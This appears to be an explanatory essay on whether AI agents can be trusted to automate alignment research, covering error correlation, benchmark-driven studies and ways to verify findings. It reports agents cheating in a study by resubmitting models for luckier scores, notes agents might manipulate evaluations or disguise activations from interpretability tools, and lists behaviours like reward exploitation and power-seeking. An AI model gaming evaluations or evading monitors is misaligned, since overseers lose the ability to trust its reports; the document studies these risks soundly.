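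In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies were hardly better. Much of the correlation between copies came from preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers that raters prefer. This training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter model. It also raised the larger model's accuracy from 68 to 78 percent, but the higher correlation made it less useful to consult several copies.

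These results support the claim that agents' errors may be unusually correlated, but the tests used short questions with fixed answers. The tests didn't measure how correlated the errors in ten interpretability findings would be. That correlation could be lower if the findings come from different experiments, or higher if they share a flawed tool.

Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of findings can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated, and the formula would miss this because it is based on pairs. Correlations can also change suddenly. Several tools that read activations might make unrelated mistakes on today's models, then all fail on a model that had learned to disguise its activations.

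### Whether other fields will solve the problem

Carlsmith is more optimistic in the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. A company that wants agents to build better AI, develop business strategies or look for cancer treatments also has to know whether the agents' work is any good. Agents that cheat or flatter their users would slow down both safety research and the development of more capable AI, so companies have strong commercial reasons to fix the problem.

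Carlsmith separates research by how people evaluate it. Some projects aim to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Others are what Carlsmith calls "normal science", where researchers interpret experiments and use each interpretation to make new predictions. People have a good record of judging both. They do worse with conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where they can only think and argue, and disagreements can last indefinitely.

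Much of interpretability is normal science in this sense. For instance, a team can test the predictions that follow from the claim that head 9.9 works only for human names. Carlsmith hopes agents will do a huge amount of such work and that people will use the results to improve their checks on conceptual research. More interpretability work could help people tell which agents deserve trust on questions that nobody can check directly.

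Inferring from a thousand labels that a model is safe is harder to classify. Carlsmith agrees that assembling different kinds of evidence into a risk assessment is at least partly conceptual, but is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of it without much help from AI until agents match the best human researchers. Bowkis and colleagues warn that mistakes in combining sound evidence could still make an assessment catastrophically wrong.

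Carlsmith also sees limits to the reassurance that other fields offer. Mistakes there may do less harm, so companies might accept an error rate that would be dangerous in a safety assessment. Agents might also speed up AI development before anyone has learned to automate the rest of science well, leaving too little time to borrow its methods. Finally, researchers usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to do good work, but less reason to believe this of an agent, so they need better evidence from the agent's work itself.

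### Research that a benchmark can decide

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well agents do when success is measured by benchmarks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models.

For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it, which nobody could change once the results were in. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark,

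share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. A method also fails if it clearly damages the target's general abilities.

| Behaviour | Share of gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success | 96% |
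| Stating something the model knows is false | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Revealing private information | 57% |
| Seeking power | 41% |
| Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Hiding uncertainty | 39% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

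Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each team of agents reported the best of roughly 150 attempts. But starting an agent from a human idea did not improve its results, so the agents don't seem to have needed such guidance.

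An earlier project produced a similar result on a single problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reports that the agents recovered 97 percent of the performance that the strong model would have gained from training on correct answers.

Monitoring in the ten-behaviour study found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the 39 became a method the study reported. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation or select its best runs.

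The study is strong evidence that agents can do useful safety research of this kind. It doesn't contradict the argument made by Bowkis and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues cite that argument and warn that their own results may not extend to research that is hard to judge.

It also contains a small example of harm building up unnoticed. The check on general abilities included 200 prompts that test whether a model follows instructions precisely. The winning method lowered this score for all ten behaviours, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Every method still passed because each drop was within the margin of error. If the methods had no effect, the chance of all ten scores falling would be 1 in 1,024. The real chance is somewhat higher because the runs shared prompts and some models, but the pattern suggests a real loss that the ten separate checks missed.

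### What benchmarks leave to people

Even crisp research tasks require judgement. Bowkis and colleagues list writing code for an experiment as a crisp task, but they acknowledge that it involves many decisions about details. No written plan covers every case the code must handle. In nearly a quarter of the interpretability projects that MechEvalAgent's developers evaluated, the code didn't match the plan.

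Repeating the work and fixing what looks wrong may not remove these errors evenly. Suppose a set of experiments contains 20 bugs, of which 10 make the target model look safer and 10 make it look more dangerous. Researchers who hope the model is safe will probably investigate the worrying results more closely. If they fix 8 of the bugs behind worrying results but only 3 of those behind reassuring ones, 7 of the 9 remaining bugs make the model look safer, even though nobody tried to mislead anyone. A team can reduce this effect by examining reassuring results as closely as worrying ones, or by reviewing the code before anyone sees the results.

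A developer also has to establish what a good benchmark score proves. Suppose agents invent a way to make models honest, and it passes every test human researchers have designed. To rely on the method, the developer needs an argument that a dishonest model would have failed those tests. If people write the argument, the agents have made the search for methods much faster, but the assurance work remains and is just as hard. If agents write it, people have to judge their reasoning, which is a fuzzy task of the kind Bowkis and colleagues describe.

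In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72 percent for the released version. That score is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the audit was also the measure Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, and it covered only behaviours the researchers had already thought to test.

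### Relying on fewer findings

If small errors are hard to find, a team can try to make its conclusion depend on fewer findings. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could examine thoroughly. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and its success would measure how much the studies had preserved. People would have less to read, but the new studies could preserve a wrong conclusion as easily as a right one. If the agent instead chose a few key papers from the original research, the team would have to trust its view of which papers matter.

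People can choose the decisive test themselves. In the example of the thousand labels, the team could take a version of the model that is known to mislead users in certain conversations and suppress every feature whose label mentions deception. If the model still misleads users, the list is missing something important, whatever its overall error rate. If the model stops, the team should suppress the same number of unrelated features to check whether any intervention of that size would have had the same effect. The test would cover only the kind of deception the team tried, but it could expose 18 missing features without anyone checking 840 labels.

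### Using methods that fail differently

Findings provide more evidence when they come from methods with unrelated weaknesses. Suppose five findings come from a sparse autoencoder and five from changing prompts and measuring behaviour. If the correlation is 0.5 within each group and zero between the groups, each group counts as 5/3 independent findings and the whole set as 3.3. If all ten shared a method, they would count as 1.8, slightly less than two unrelated findings.

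Varying the agents helps less. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, and the group was worth 2.05 forecasters instead of about 1.6. Mixing two model families raised this to about 2.2. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

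Two methods that look different may still miss the same behaviours, and a team can check for this by testing both on models whose hidden behaviours it already knows. Suppose each method misses 20 of the 56 AuditBench targets. If the misses were unrelated, both methods would miss about 7 of the same targets (20 × 20/56 ≈ 7). If both miss 15, the second method adds much less protection than its own success rate suggests. This test measures the overlap only for planted behaviours, and the methods might share different weaknesses on natural ones.

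### Training on tasks with known answers

Developers could also train agents to be better at hard judgements. Direct human feedback won't work if the humans are systematically wrong, so Bowkis and colleagues consider training on a related task that people can check. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would get better at designing new ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict a flawed measure. Nobody can directly confirm that the skill has carried over, because people can't reliably judge the new tests.

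Another approach is to divide a hard judgement into parts that people can assess more easily. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help even if some parts remain difficult, as long as each is easier than the whole. But most existing schemes assume that the answers combine simply, like the steps of a proof. A safety assessment combines probabilities whose errors are related, and correct answers to every part can still produce a wrong overall assessment.

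Researchers can study both approaches on problems that only seem uncheckable. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts judge answers to questions that only experts can settle. They also suggest using completed research too recent to be in the agent's training data. An interpretability team could give an agent the separate measurements from such a study, withhold the conclusion, and ask how likely each of several possible conclusions is. Some of the measurements should share a flaw that the team knows about. An agent that becomes more confident with each of these flawed measurements is counting the same evidence more than once.
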